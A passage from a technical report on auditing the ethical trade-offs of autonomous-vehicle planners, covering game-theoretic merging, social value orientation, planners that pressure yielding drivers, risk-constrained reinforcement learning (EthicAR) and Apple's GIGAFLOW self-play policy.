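for every alternative *γ*ᵢ. In a Stackelberg solution, one player leads and the other follows. The leader works out the follower's best reply, *r*(*u*₁), to each of its own possible actions and then minimises *J*₁(*u*₁, *r*(*u*₁)).

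The difference shows up in a merge with two choices each. The payoffs here are invented, and higher is better.

| | Driver brakes | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes first | car +3, driver −4 | car −100, driver −100 |
| Car waits | car −1, driver −5 | car 0, driver 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the car to go and the driver to brake, because each choice is the best response to the other. It is also an equilibrium for the car to wait and the driver to keep going. A Stackelberg solution selects between them by making one player the leader. If the car leads, it goes first, because the driver would rather brake than crash, and if the driver leads, the car waits. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so an engineer who makes the car the leader is also deciding that the driver must give way.

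Schwarting and colleagues observe that the first car to reach a four-way stop is a natural leader, but that many traffic situations have none. They solve for a Nash equilibrium instead, which treats the drivers symmetrically but doesn't determine which equilibrium to use when there are two.

### The iterative linear-quadratic method

Exact solutions to games like these usually take too long to compute in a moving car. Games with linear motion and quadratic costs are easy to solve because there is a known formula for them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solve the hard game by solving a series of these simpler games.

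1. Guess a strategy for every player and simulate the traffic that results.
2. Around that simulated path, replace the equations of motion with linear ones, so that a small change in steering has a proportional effect.
3. Around the same path, replace each player's cost with a quadratic curve of matching slope and curvature.
4. Solve this simplified game exactly, working backwards from the end of the period. The solution gives each player a rule, *u*ᵢ = *û*ᵢ − *P*ᵢδ*x* − *α*ᵢ. Here *û*ᵢ is the command from the last round, *P*ᵢδ*x* corrects for any departure from the simulated path, and *α*ᵢ shifts the command towards a lower cost.
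5. Apply only a small fraction of the shift, such as a hundredth, because the approximations fail far from the simulated path. Go back to step 1 with the new strategies, and stop when the path no longer changes.

On a laptop, the method took less than a quarter of a second to solve a five-second game in which two cars and a pedestrian crossed paths at an intersection. The cars swerved slightly to avoid each other and gave the pedestrian extra room. The method also controlled a small wheeled robot that had to cross a room with two people in it. The robot re-solved the game every 0.25 seconds, as a predictive controller does. When one person made an unexpected sharp turn, the robot changed course and kept its distance.

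The method is not guaranteed to reach an answer, and any answer it does reach may not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the approximations leave out some of the ways in which one player's commands affect another's costs. An experiment in which three simulated people had to swap places in a narrow hallway matters more for ethics. The researchers started the solver from 500 random guesses. Almost all the runs ended in one of three patterns, and in each pattern one or more people incurred a slightly higher cost to let the others through. The cost function was the same in every run, so the starting guess determined who made way. In five runs that fit none of these patterns, the people came within half a metre of each other, although the cost function penalised any distance under a metre.

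That penalty is the square of the shortfall, so the one-metre gap is a trade-off rather than an ethical constraint, as with the squared slack penalties discussed earlier. The method requires smooth costs, so a squared penalty is a natural choice. Other game solvers enforce hard limits, including the one Schwarting and colleagues use.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also note that their model assumes that everyone tries to avoid a collision. The robot's plans therefore rely on people to do part of the avoiding, and may be less cautious than those of a planner that doesn't use a game.

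### Social value orientation

Schwarting and colleagues wanted a game in which drivers could differ in how much they care about one another. They took a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person divides rewards between themselves and someone else. It is an angle, φ, and it enters a driver's utility like this:

*g*₁ = cos(φ₁) × *r*₁ + sin(φ₁) × *r*₂,

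where *r*₁ is the driver's own payoff and *r*₂ is the other driver's. At 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other's payoff. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts both equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other's. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other's loss. In psychological studies that the researchers cite, about half of people come out as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic.

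In the merge above, the car gains 3 and the driver loses 4 if the car goes first, and both get 0 if it waits. The car's utility from going first is therefore 3 cos φ − 4 sin φ. This is positive at 0° and falls to zero when tan φ = 3/4, at about 37°. A car with a larger φ waits. The tangent of φ is the weight the car gives to the driver's loss relative to its own, so at 37° it counts each unit of the driver's loss as three quarters of a unit of its own. A prosocial car at 45° would wait here but would go first if its own gain were 5.

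The software has to infer a human driver's φ. The researchers first used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain recorded driving. With that reward function fixed, the software predicts how a driver would move under various values of φ, compares each prediction with what the driver does, and favours the values that fit best. It repeats this as the scene unfolds.

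They tested the predictions on 92 merges onto a congested stretch of US Highway 101, taken from NGSIM, a US government collection of recorded traffic. The baseline treated other vehicles as obstacles that keep to their lanes. With the baseline's squared position error set to 1, a game between purely egoistic drivers had an error of 0.947. The error fell to 0.821 when each driver was given the single best-fitting φ for the whole interaction, and to 0.753 when φ was updated along the way. This last result is the 25% improvement that the paper reports, and it corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in the root-mean-square distance between predicted and actual positions, because squaring magnifies the change. The game alone reduced the squared error by only about 5%, and φ accounted for the rest of the gain.

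In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at first, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then egoistic again after closing up, all within seconds. A weight that changes this quickly is hard to regard as a measure of character, though it may still usefully summarize what a driver is about to do.

The researchers tested the automated car only in simulation. In the merging test, the other driver's true φ was 80°. The car's estimate of φ was poor while the two vehicles were far apart, settled near the true value as they competed for the same space, and became less accurate afterwards. In the other test, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. It correctly predicted that two egoistic drivers would not slow down for it, waited for them, and turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed and left a gap.

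None of this determines what the car's own φ should be. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial value may be desirable, but they also let the car become more competitive when it merges, as they found human drivers do. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) tested six values of a similar "selfishness factor" with 21 people on a simulated highway. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared egoistic and altruistic forms of courtesy. In moderate and heavy traffic, the egoistic form kept vehicles moving better but was less safe. Whoever sets φ for a large fleet is therefore trading delay against safety for everyone on the road, including people who never meet one of its cars.

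### Gains over planners without a game

In their survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) write that game-based models combined with learning outperform traditional simulation methods on highways, slip roads, roundabouts and intersections without signals. How much this means depends on what the game-based planner is compared with. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found their planner more efficient than one that treated a human driver as a moving obstacle, which is a weak baseline because that kind of planner freezes.

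Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, made a harder comparison, against state-of-the-art planners. Their planner scored 11% higher on lane changes in dense traffic, all in simulation. It starts with a trained network's forecast of several possible paths for each nearby vehicle, and a list of candidate paths for the car. In each round, it goes through the vehicles, including the car itself, and multiplies the weight on each of a vehicle's paths by e^(*cR*), where *R* is how well the path would serve that vehicle given what the others seem likely to do. The confidence, *c*, depends on how well the game fits the other driver's recent movements compared with the original forecast. If one path is better than another by one unit of *R*, its relative weight grows by a factor of 2.7 per round when *c* is 1, but only by 1.1 when *c* is 0.1. So when a driver doesn't behave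 as the game predicts, the car returns towards ordinary, more cautious planning.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, deal with the same doubt by giving each player several possible types, such as aggressive and conservative, and planning for the average over them. Suppose the driver in the merge refuses to brake with probability *p*. An egoistic car then expects 3(1 − *p*) − 100*p* from going first, which is better than waiting only if *p* is below 2.9%. Their main advance is speed. The method handles more road users than earlier centralised and decentralised solvers, and they ran it in both simulations and real-world experiments. But it assumes that all players assign the same probabilities to one another's types, and a driver who has never seen an automated car is unlikely to share the car's view of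 who is aggressive.

The 25% gain in prediction and the 11% gain in planning were both measured without an automated car driving in public traffic. Schwarting and colleagues used road recordings to learn drivers' rewards and to test predictions, but the recorded drivers couldn't react to anything the software did. Simulated drivers do react, but in ways that somebody programmed. The studies support the claim that these planners adapt better to simulated drivers, and make it plausible that they would also adapt better to real ones.

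### Auditing a game planner

An auditor with access to the code can read the car's φ, which isn't possible with most learned policies. If φ changes with the situation, the auditor also needs the rule that changes it and a log of the values the car used. Even a fixed, published φ leaves many questions unanswered.

The weight given to the other driver multiplies an estimate of that driver's payoff. If the car estimates the driver's loss from braking as 2 when it is actually 4, the threshold for waiting rises from 37° to 56°, and a prosocial car with a φ of 45° merges instead of waiting. In this merge, an observer couldn't distinguish that car from a more selfish one with a φ of 27° and a correct estimate. The observer could use Schwarting and colleagues' method to estimate the automated car's φ, but the result would depend on the payoffs they assumed.

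The choice of equilibrium can matter more than φ. In the payoff table, if the driver is already going to brake, the car's best reply is to go first at every φ from 0° to 90°. Even a perfect altruist would go, because waiting would leave the driver with −5 instead of −4. Both equilibria therefore exist across this range, and a solver that settles on the wrong one will make a courteous car cut other drivers off. The 37° threshold comes from comparing the two outcomes directly, as a leader would, which a Nash solver may never do.

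The solver's starting guess can affect which equilibrium it finds, as it did in the hallway. On their robot, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues started the first calculation with every player's strategy at zero and each later one from the previous answer. This is sensible engineering, but an arbitrary early choice about who goes first can carry over from one plan to the next. An auditor who can run the software should repeat important scenes from many starting guesses and count how often a different person gives way. If the count is high, the published φ doesn't describe the car's priorities very well.

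Approximation also adds errors. Distelzweig and colleagues run their procedure for a fixed number of rounds, whether or not it has converged, and take the candidate paths for other vehicles from a trained network. To explain why the car pulled out at a given moment, an auditor would need the network's forecast, the confidence value and the weights after the last round.

### Pushing drivers who give way

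A planner that predicts people will brake for it can benefit from making them brake. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that learns a model of human drivers' rewards and then picks the action that draws the most useful response. It merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to get them to move to a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. The optimisation produced these tactics without anyone programming them.

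Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) object in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that as planners of this kind improve, cars go from too timid to too aggressive, cutting people off and inching forward to claim the right of way. (Anca Dragan co-wrote both papers, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project.) Such cars also burden some drivers more than others. With the payoffs used here, an egoistic car goes first only if it estimates at least a 97.1% chance that the driver will brake, so it pushes in front of considerate and nervous drivers and waits for aggressive ones.

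The same reasoning puts a cyclist at a greater disadvantage. She has far more to lose in a collision than a driver, so a model of her best reply predicts that she will brake where a driver would keep going. The planner then treats her vulnerability as willingness to give way. These studies tested planners against drivers, not cyclists, but the conclusion follows from the model whenever the car's own utility gives her losses little weight.

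Sadigh defended the approach in a later article, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Human drivers influence each other all the time, for instance by edging into a lane to ask for space, and Sadigh argues that a car designed to account for this can steer people towards safer outcomes. Her planner also avoids merging in front of a driver who seems distracted. This safeguards against crashes, but it protects only people who might fail to respond, so an attentive driver who always gives way still loses out.

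Another reply is that people stop giving way. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each meet a car of this type 36 times. They rewarded the car for slowing the human down, so the experiment shows how people react when a planner pushes, not how often an ordinary planner would. At first participants tended to yield, but by the end they passed the car more often or got further along the road. The roundabout in the online study was an exception, since few people had yielded there to begin with.

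This is only modestly reassuring, because participants in the study lost points when they crashed, and people who risk real injury may go on yielding for much longer. On real roads, a fleet will also keep meeting drivers for the first time. If people do adapt, a car that still predicts they will brake becomes more dangerous. Sagheb and colleagues respond with a planner that models the adaptation and keeps its influence over time. They present this as a way to regulate influence, but in a car with a selfish reward it would remove the limit that drivers' learning places on the car.

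The most direct remedy is to change what the car wants. Sun and colleagues add a courtesy term to its cost:

*C* = *C*ˢᵉˡᶠ + *λ* × max(0, *C*ᴴ − *C*ᵃˡᵗ),

where *C*ᴴ is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, *C*ᵃˡᵗ is what it would have been in some alternative situation, and *λ* sets how much the difference matters. In the merge, the driver loses 4 compared with an undisturbed journey and the car gains 3, so the car waits if *λ* is above 0.75. That is the tangent of 37°, the same exchange rate as before. In simulation, a larger *λ* made the car leave more room when merging, or wait and merge behind the human. When the researchers fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes and tried them on 53 others, the version with courtesy came closer to what human drivers had done.

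Someone still has to choose the alternative situation against which inconvenience is measured. This choice can reverse the result, so two manufacturers could publish the same *λ* and have cars that give way to different people. Sun and colleagues simulated a human driver turning right into the path of an automated car. When the alternative was a road without the automated car, or a car that did all it could to help, the automated car slowed down and let the driver in. When the alternative was the car carrying on as before, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car caused no extra inconvenience and went first.

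The researchers also call *λ* "difficult to set", and doubt that copying human drivers is the right way to set it. Their car was courteous to one person at a time, and in one simulation it reversed to block a third vehicle so that person could get past.

An auditor can look for this kind of exploitation without deciding how much weight the car should give other drivers. The auditor runs the same merge many times, changing only how readily the simulated driver brakes, and records how often the car goes first and how hard the driver then has to brake. Some difference between drivers is reasonable, since the car should hold back from someone who won't stop. If the drivers who brake most readily also have to brake hardest, the car is taking advantage of them.

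## Reinforcement learning with a limit on risk, and by self-play

A predictive controller or a game planner calculates each manoeuvre from a written cost function. In reinforcement learning, the written formula only guides the training. The finished car runs a network in which an auditor can't find a separate term for the cyclist. Developers can still try to keep some control over the result. Researchers in Dresden set a limit on risk while training a policy named EthicAR. In its GIGAFLOW project, Apple fed the weights of the reward function into the network as inputs so that someone could change them later.

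### Turning a limit into a price

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, describe EthicAR, which they trained with the Munich planner's risk cost. The paper was titled *Learning to Drive Ethically* in August 2025 and had its new title by November. The new title fits the work better, because the experiments measure estimated risk and do not establish whether the driving is ethical.

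A developer who wants a quick but careful policy could simply subtract a penalty for risk from the reward. This takes a trade-off weight, and nobody knows beforehand which weight will lead to an acceptable amount of risk. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. Each step brings a reward *r* and a separate cost *c*, and the task is to

maximise E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ ], subject to E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ*c*ₜ ] ≤ *d*,

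where *d* is the limit and *γ*, as before, makes later steps count for less. The training algorithm then turns the limit back into a weight, but one that it adjusts as it goes. Write *J*ʳ for the expected total reward and *J*ᶜ for the expected total cost. The policy trains to raise

*L* = *J*ʳ − *λ*(*J*ᶜ − *d*),

and at intervals the algorithm updates *λ*, the Lagrange multiplier:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*J*ᶜ − *d*)).

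Here *η* is a small step size. The multiplier sets how heavily risk is penalized. It rises while the policy's average cost is above the limit, making risky driving less worthwhile, and falls when the cost is below the limit, though never below zero.

Suppose that overtaking a cyclist brings a reward of 10 and a risk of 1.0, waiting behind her brings a reward of 7 and a risk of 0.2, and the limit on average risk is 0.6. Training subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of risk. When the penalty is zero, the policy overtakes. Its risk is 0.4 over the limit, so the penalty rises. At a penalty of 3.75 per unit, both choices are worth 6.25. Above that, the policy waits, its risk is 0.4 under the limit, and the penalty falls. Training can settle on a policy that overtakes half the time and waits the other half. This policy meets the limit because its average risk is exactly 0.6, but the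 risk is still 1.0 in half of its encounters with the cyclist.

This limit applies to the average cost over the training scenes, so the policy can take more risk in some scenes if it takes less in others. It is easily mistaken for an ethical constraint like the maximum-risk rule in the Munich planner, which applied to every plan. If half of the training scenes were empty roads with no cost, the policy in the example could overtake at a cost of 1.0 in every remaining scene and still average 0.5. An auditor therefore needs to know the mix of scenes as well as the limit. The final value of *λ* is also worth asking for, because it is the exchange rate between reward and risk that training produced without any engineer choosing it.

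Someone chooses the limit *d*. Li, Yuan and colleagues trained a merging policy in which the limit reflects how much risk the user will accept, and model predictive control carries out the policy's decisions. This may suit a passenger who finds automated cars too timid, but part of the risk in a merge falls on the driver behind, who has no say in the setting.

Other methods work on individual situations. In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues lower the estimated value of any action that their network classes as unsafe in the present state. This discourages the policy from choosing that action, however well the policy has behaved elsewhere. They report near-maximal safety on driving and other control tasks. The protection depends on how accurately the network learns to classify actions as unsafe, so an auditor would have to test that classification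 directly.

### Learning from rare moments

EthicAR's reward covers speed, progress and smoothness, with fixed scores for arriving and for crashing. In the ethical mode, the risk cost combines the Munich planner's Bayes, equality and maximin terms with equal weights. In the selfish mode, it includes only the average risk to the automated car. A third policy, which Li and Okhrin call the standard mode, is trained on the reward alone.

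Most driving is uneventful, and the cost is close to zero at nearly every step. A policy that learns from a random sample of its past experience will hardly ever see the moments that matter. EthicAR uses prioritised experience replay, which draws a stored moment *i* with probability

*P*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^*α* / Σ *p*ⱼ^*α*.

The priority *p*ᵢ is the size of the network's prediction error at that moment, which is the gap between the total it predicted and the better estimate available one step later. The exponent *α* sets how strongly the priorities affect sampling. If a memory holds 999 dull moments with an error of 0.01 each and one near miss with an error of 1, random sampling draws the near miss about once in 1,000 times. Prioritised sampling with *α* at 1 draws it about once in 11.

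EthicAR predicts both reward and cost, and the priority combines the errors in the two predictions. Li and Okhrin give more weight to whichever error is larger at the time, up to five sixths of the total, so that a surprising danger can outweigh a routine error about speed.

Replay changes how often training uses dangerous moments, but it does not place a higher value on safety. The algorithm shrinks the update from each frequently drawn moment by multiplying it by 1/(*NP*ᵢ)^*β*, where *N* is the number of stored moments. This correction becomes complete as *β* approaches 1. The policy learns about rare risks more steadily, but *λ* still sets the penalty for those risks.

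For each decision, the network outputs a position across the road, a target speed and the time, up to two seconds, in which to reach them. A conventional planner fits smooth polynomial curves to these targets, and separate standard controllers adjust the speed and the steering. This split makes training easier and lets an auditor log the targets. The log could show that at a given moment the policy set a target of 8 metres per second and a position half a metre further left, and whether the controllers achieved it. If the car passes too close, the log shows which part was at fault, but not why the policy set that position.

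The policy also receives a structured description of the scene rather than camera images. This input contains the car's own speed and heading, the next two points on its route, the eight nearest vehicles, and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, so it would omit a fifth pedestrian in a crowd. Li and Okhrin assume that perception supplies all this accurately.

### EthicAR on scenes it had not seen

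Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR in the MetaDrive simulator on scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from six American cities. They kept another 75 scenes for testing. They trained with risk limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1, and compared EthicAR with weaker versions, including one without prioritised replay and one whose network had no memory of earlier moments. The table gives average risks at the strictest limit, with the spread after the ± sign. The standard policy had no limit.

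| Policy | Cost in training | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| EthicAR | selfish | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| EthicAR | ethical | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |
| Without replay | selfish | 0.154 ± 0.128 | 0.044 ± 0.016 |
| Without replay | ethical | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |
| Without memory | selfish | 0.158 ± 0.131 | 0.044 ± 0.012 |
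| Without memory | ethical | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.046 ± 0.023 |

Compared with the standard policy, ethical EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82% and the risk to its own car by 65%. The ethical policy's risk to others averaged 0.071, with a spread as large as the average, so some scenes must have been considerably more dangerous. The limit applies to average cost, so it doesn't account for the greater danger to people in those scenes.

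Li and Okhrin also looked for the worst moments, which they defined as those with less than two seconds to a collision and a risk to others above 0.25. The standard policy had the most of these moments and ethical EthicAR the fewest. In the abstract of the November version, they also report that the policy had 25–45% fewer conflicts across two benchmarks and five random seeds, apparently compared with other policies that completed their trips about as often. This reduction is in conflicts rather than average risk, so it can't be checked against the table.

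One of the four scenes they describe in detail resembles the cyclist case from the start of this report. The car follows a cyclist on a two-way road while dense traffic fills the opposite lane. The standard policy and both weaker versions pulled out and tried to overtake with little room. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, and its risk to others never rose above about 0.1. In another scene, the car had a cyclist on its right when a vehicle turned into the road ahead. EthicAR moved slightly left to give the cyclist room and let the other vehicle in, although EthicAR had the right of way. The standard policy and the version without replay both crashed. Li and Okhrin chose these scenes themselves, so the scenes illustrate the average results but add little independent support for them.

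The overtaking scene also shows that time to collision can be a misleading measure of risk. The time to collision with the cyclist started at 3.2 seconds and became infinite as soon as the car pointed past her, because on their current headings the two would never meet. The standard policy began its close pass at that moment, so a test that relied on time to collision would have scored the situation as safe just as the gap became the problem.

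### A training label is weak evidence

The Dresden results give an auditor several reasons not to infer much from a manufacturer's statement that it trained its policy on an ethical cost.

The selfish policy, trained on the car's own risk, reduced the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.099, about nine tenths of the reduction achieved with the ethical cost. The Munich planner showed the same pattern. The gap between 0.099 and 0.071 is a little over twice its standard error if the 75 scenes are independent and the spreads are standard deviations across them. The gap is probably real, but it is small compared with the effect of including any risk cost at all.

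In five of six comparisons across the three limits, the weaker versions, one without memory and one without replay, produced a policy more dangerous to others when trained on the ethical cost than when trained on the selfish cost. Without memory, for example, the ethical policy imposed a risk of 0.213 on others, against 0.158 for the selfish one. Li and Okhrin attribute such reversals to ineffective training. The version without memory did not consistently keep its cost under the limit even during training, and the version without replay struggled to learn from the cost at all. The ethical cost is harder to learn because it combines several people's risks and a worst case, so a policy that learns it badly can protect people less than one trained well on an easier objective.

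A stricter limit isn't reliable evidence either. As the limit went from 1 to 0.75 to 0.6, ethical EthicAR's risk to others fell from 0.099 to 0.088 to 0.071. Selfish EthicAR's rose from 0.119 to 0.157, then fell to 0.099, although the paper describes a steady fall in both modes. The limit also applies to a different cost in each mode, so a limit of 0.6 can require quite different amounts of care in the two.

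The risk figures need checking. In a left-turn scene, the standard policy's risk to others reached 0.7 without a collision. Risk is probability times harm, so unless the figure adds up several people's risks, the harm alone was at least 0.7. With the constants that Li and Okhrin list, this requires a change in speed of about 29 metres per second, or more than 100 kilometres an hour, which seems implausible for two cars turning left. Perhaps the software takes speeds in kilometres per hour. The code is public, so an auditor could check this. Until someone does, it's safer to use these numbers to compare policies than to read them as chances of serious injury.

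The probability half of the formula raises a question that matters more for cyclists. It first tests whether the outline of the car would overlap the outline of the other road user at a given moment. If they do not overlap, the probability is zero. If they do, it is

*P* = exp(−*D*²/2),

where *D* is the distance from the car to the other's predicted position, measured in units of the forecast's uncertainty. Unless the outlines include a safety margin, a plan that clears the cyclist's predicted position by ten centimetres carries no risk in this calculation, and training has no reason to discourage it. Li and Okhrin also name forecasts of pedestrians' and cyclists' paths as a future extension, since the present prediction model covers vehicles. The cost is therefore likely to be least accurate for the people with the least protection.

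The Dresden study is useful to an auditor for its design. Li and Okhrin tested policies with different training on the same unseen scenes and recorded the risk to each party separately. The reversals are visible only because the study included a selfish policy for comparison. A developer could supply the same kind of comparison with any claim about ethical training.

### GIGAFLOW and self-play

Unlike EthicAR, GIGAFLOW did not train on recordings of human traffic. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained its policy at Apple by self-play, in which the learner's opponents are copies of itself, a method also used to train chess and Go programs. One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulator, and learned from what happened to nearly all of them.

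The simulator ran 38,400 small worlds at once on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Each world held up to 150 road users with random starting points and destinations. The system simulated 7.2 million kilometres of driving per hour. A full training run took less than ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the quoted price of under five dollars per million kilometres, computing for the full run cost less than $8,000. The driving network has about three million parameters, compared with ten billion in NVIDIA's Alpamayo, but it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

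The policy learned in stages. After a hundred million simulated steps, cars in a test with blocked lanes left the road and crashed. After a billion, they could drive forward and avoid collisions, but they couldn't cross several lanes to get round the blockage. Merging became reliable only after a hundred billion. Nobody scripted these manoeuvres or wrote a rule about which cars should let others in.

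The researchers made some of the other drivers behave badly so that the policy would not rely on others driving well. Up to 5% sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard for no reason. This addresses the concern that game-theoretic planners may depend on other people to help avoid collisions.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, and it beat every earlier system on each, including those built for that benchmark alone. The benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights and rewards progress. A policy can therefore score well on nuPlan even if it habitually runs red lights, which most people would call dangerous.

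In nuPlan the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers watched every one and blamed none on the policy. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Counting only those five lowers the Waymax rate from one collision in 236 scenes to one in about 8,800, but the developers were judging their own system. The paper includes videos of the reported infractions so that outsiders can review them, which is more than most companies offer for crashes on the road.

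The best-known result is 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. That distance is nearly four times the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is weak. Every road user in this test was a copy of the same policy, with its weights set to favour safety, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances and let the cars react more often than in training. The figures also imply an average speed of only about 20 kilometres an hour. The result shows that these cars rarely hit one another, but not how often they would hit a person who drives differently.

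### Reward weights as an input

GIGAFLOW's reward is a sum of nine terms. They cover reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane keeping, speed, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light and time spent. Write *R*ₖ for the *k*-th term and *α*ₖ for its weight:

*R* = Σ *α*ₖ*R*ₖ.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the developer fixes the weights and trains one policy for them. Apple's simulator drew new weights for each road user at the start of every episode and gave them to the network along with the scene, so that the policy has the form

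*a* = π(*s*, *α*).

Each road user saw its own weights but not anyone else's, so one network learned a range of driving styles. Some drivers were cautious, some ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. After training, an operator can change the style by changing the weights. When the researchers lowered the weight on red lights, the policy became more likely to run them.

This lets an auditor test different settings without retraining the policy. EthicAR has to be retrained to see the effect of a different limit, and the new policy may differ for reasons unrelated to the limit. With GIGAFLOW, the auditor can put the car behind the cyclist, hold everything else fixed, raise the collision weight step by step and measure the gap at each setting. If the gap grows smoothly, the weight does roughly what its name suggests. If the gap shrinks at any step, the name is misleading in that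 scene. The auditor can also double every weight, a check that requires no opinion about good driving. Doubling leaves the best policy unchanged because it doubles the score of every choice. If the auditor can scale all nine terms and stay within the range used in training, a car that drives differently after the doubling is responding to something other than the trade-offs.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) provides some outside evidence that the weights work. It describes an attempt to reproduce the GIGAFLOW approach in a different simulator, PufferDrive. Changing the reward weights produced the intended variety of behaviour, even though the policies drove less well than Apple's. This suggests that the link between weights and behaviour does not depend on one unusually successful training run.

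The first limit on what an auditor can learn from the weights is that none of the nine terms separates harm to people outside the car from harm to its passengers. The collision term covers vehicles and pedestrians and adds a penalty for speed, so an auditor can make the car more careful overall but can't measure how much of its passengers' safety it would give up to protect a cyclist. A developer could add a term for this, but without training scenes in which the two interests conflict, the network would not learn to respond to it.

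A software update could also change a fleet's settings without any retraining. An audit of a conventional learned policy covers the trained network, but an audit of this one covers the network only at the settings tested. The auditor would therefore need a log of the settings that the cars used on the road, as with the value of φ in a game planner.

Finally, some of the policy's priorities come from the discount on later rewards rather than from the weights. The discount makes a reward worth less the longer it takes to arrive. Suppose *γ* is 0.99 and the policy decides every 0.3 seconds. Waiting ten seconds at a red light then reduces the value of reaching the goal by 28%, and waiting a minute reduces it by 87%. If the penalty for running the light is half the value of the goal, the best policy waits at the short light and runs the long one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues knew this and kept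 every red light in training to ten seconds or less, so road users with a high weight on stop lines never did better by running one. The researchers report that the policy also waits at much longer lights, because it reacts to the present scene and doesn't plan around how long a light will last.

The fix seems to work, but an auditor who read only the weights would miss it. The stop-line weight lets the car trade crossing the line against losing time, and the car treats red lights as a firm limit partly because someone shortened the lights in the simulator. A later developer who made the lights more realistic could bring the problem back without changing the reward function. Tests should therefore include waits much longer than any in training, both at red lights and behind the cyclist, since a car that stays behind her for 20 seconds may not do so for three minutes.

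### From simulators to roads

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked only in simulation, and that nobody should make claims about the physical world before the policy has transferred to it. The same caution applies to EthicAR. Both policies received positions and speeds directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from sensors. GIGAFLOW added some noise and hid distant road users, and its policy coped with errors in the recorded data behind nuPlan and Waymax. Because those errors came from real sensors, the benchmark results are better evidence than results from a clean simulator would be. Still, the benchmark scenes last 8 to 14 seconds, simple driving formulas control the other vehicles, and the nuPlan pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

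*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses perception. The researchers rebuilt GIGAFLOW as a teacher with 2.7 million parameters and trained it for 25 billion steps, a small fraction of Apple's trillion. The teacher receives everyone's exact position. They then trained a second network, the student, which receives only simulated camera images. As the student drives, it learns to copy what the teacher would have done in each situation the student gets into. This took roughly 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a driving score of 60 than reinforcement learning directly from images. The researchers then adapted the student to real camera images and evaluated it on HUGSIM and NAVSIM-v2, two benchmarks built from real-world driving data.

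This brings self-play closer to the end-to-end systems that companies put in cars, but makes it harder to audit, because the student learns by copying the teacher rather than by training on the reward. Its copying errors may be largest in rare scenes, where the teacher gave it few examples. To use the reward weights as evidence about the student, an auditor would have to show that the student responds to changes in them as the teacher does.

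Pure self-play can also produce driving conventions that are effective but "alien" and incompatible with people, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). (Eugene Vinitsky worked on both this paper and GIGAFLOW.) The merge in the previous section shows how this can happen, because it had two equilibria, one where the car goes first and one where it waits. A population of identical cars can settle on either and never crash, because every car follows the same convention. If one of those cars drives among people who follow the other convention, both parties go at once or both hesitate. Testing the car only among copies of itself would not reveal this problem, even over millions of kilometres.

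Cornelisse and colleagues add a small amount of human driving data to the self-play. This is a sensible remedy, but it brings back a problem with imitation, because human conventions include passing cyclists too closely. GIGAFLOW, which trained without any human data, scored 0.62 on a Waymo benchmark for realistic driving, ahead of several systems that had learned from recordings. But a measure of overall realism can miss a disagreement about who goes first at a narrow gap, and that disagreement may cause a crash. An auditor would learn more by putting human drivers in a simulator with the policy and counting how often both moved or both stopped.

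*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* examines which traffic rules self-play policies picked up and where their driving differed from that of people. The study was motivated by plans to run such a policy on the roads of Tartu, Estonia. In August 2026 that deployment was still a longer-term goal, and the policies had not matched GIGAFLOW's performance even in simulation.

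## Checking the reward: written penalties and human ratings

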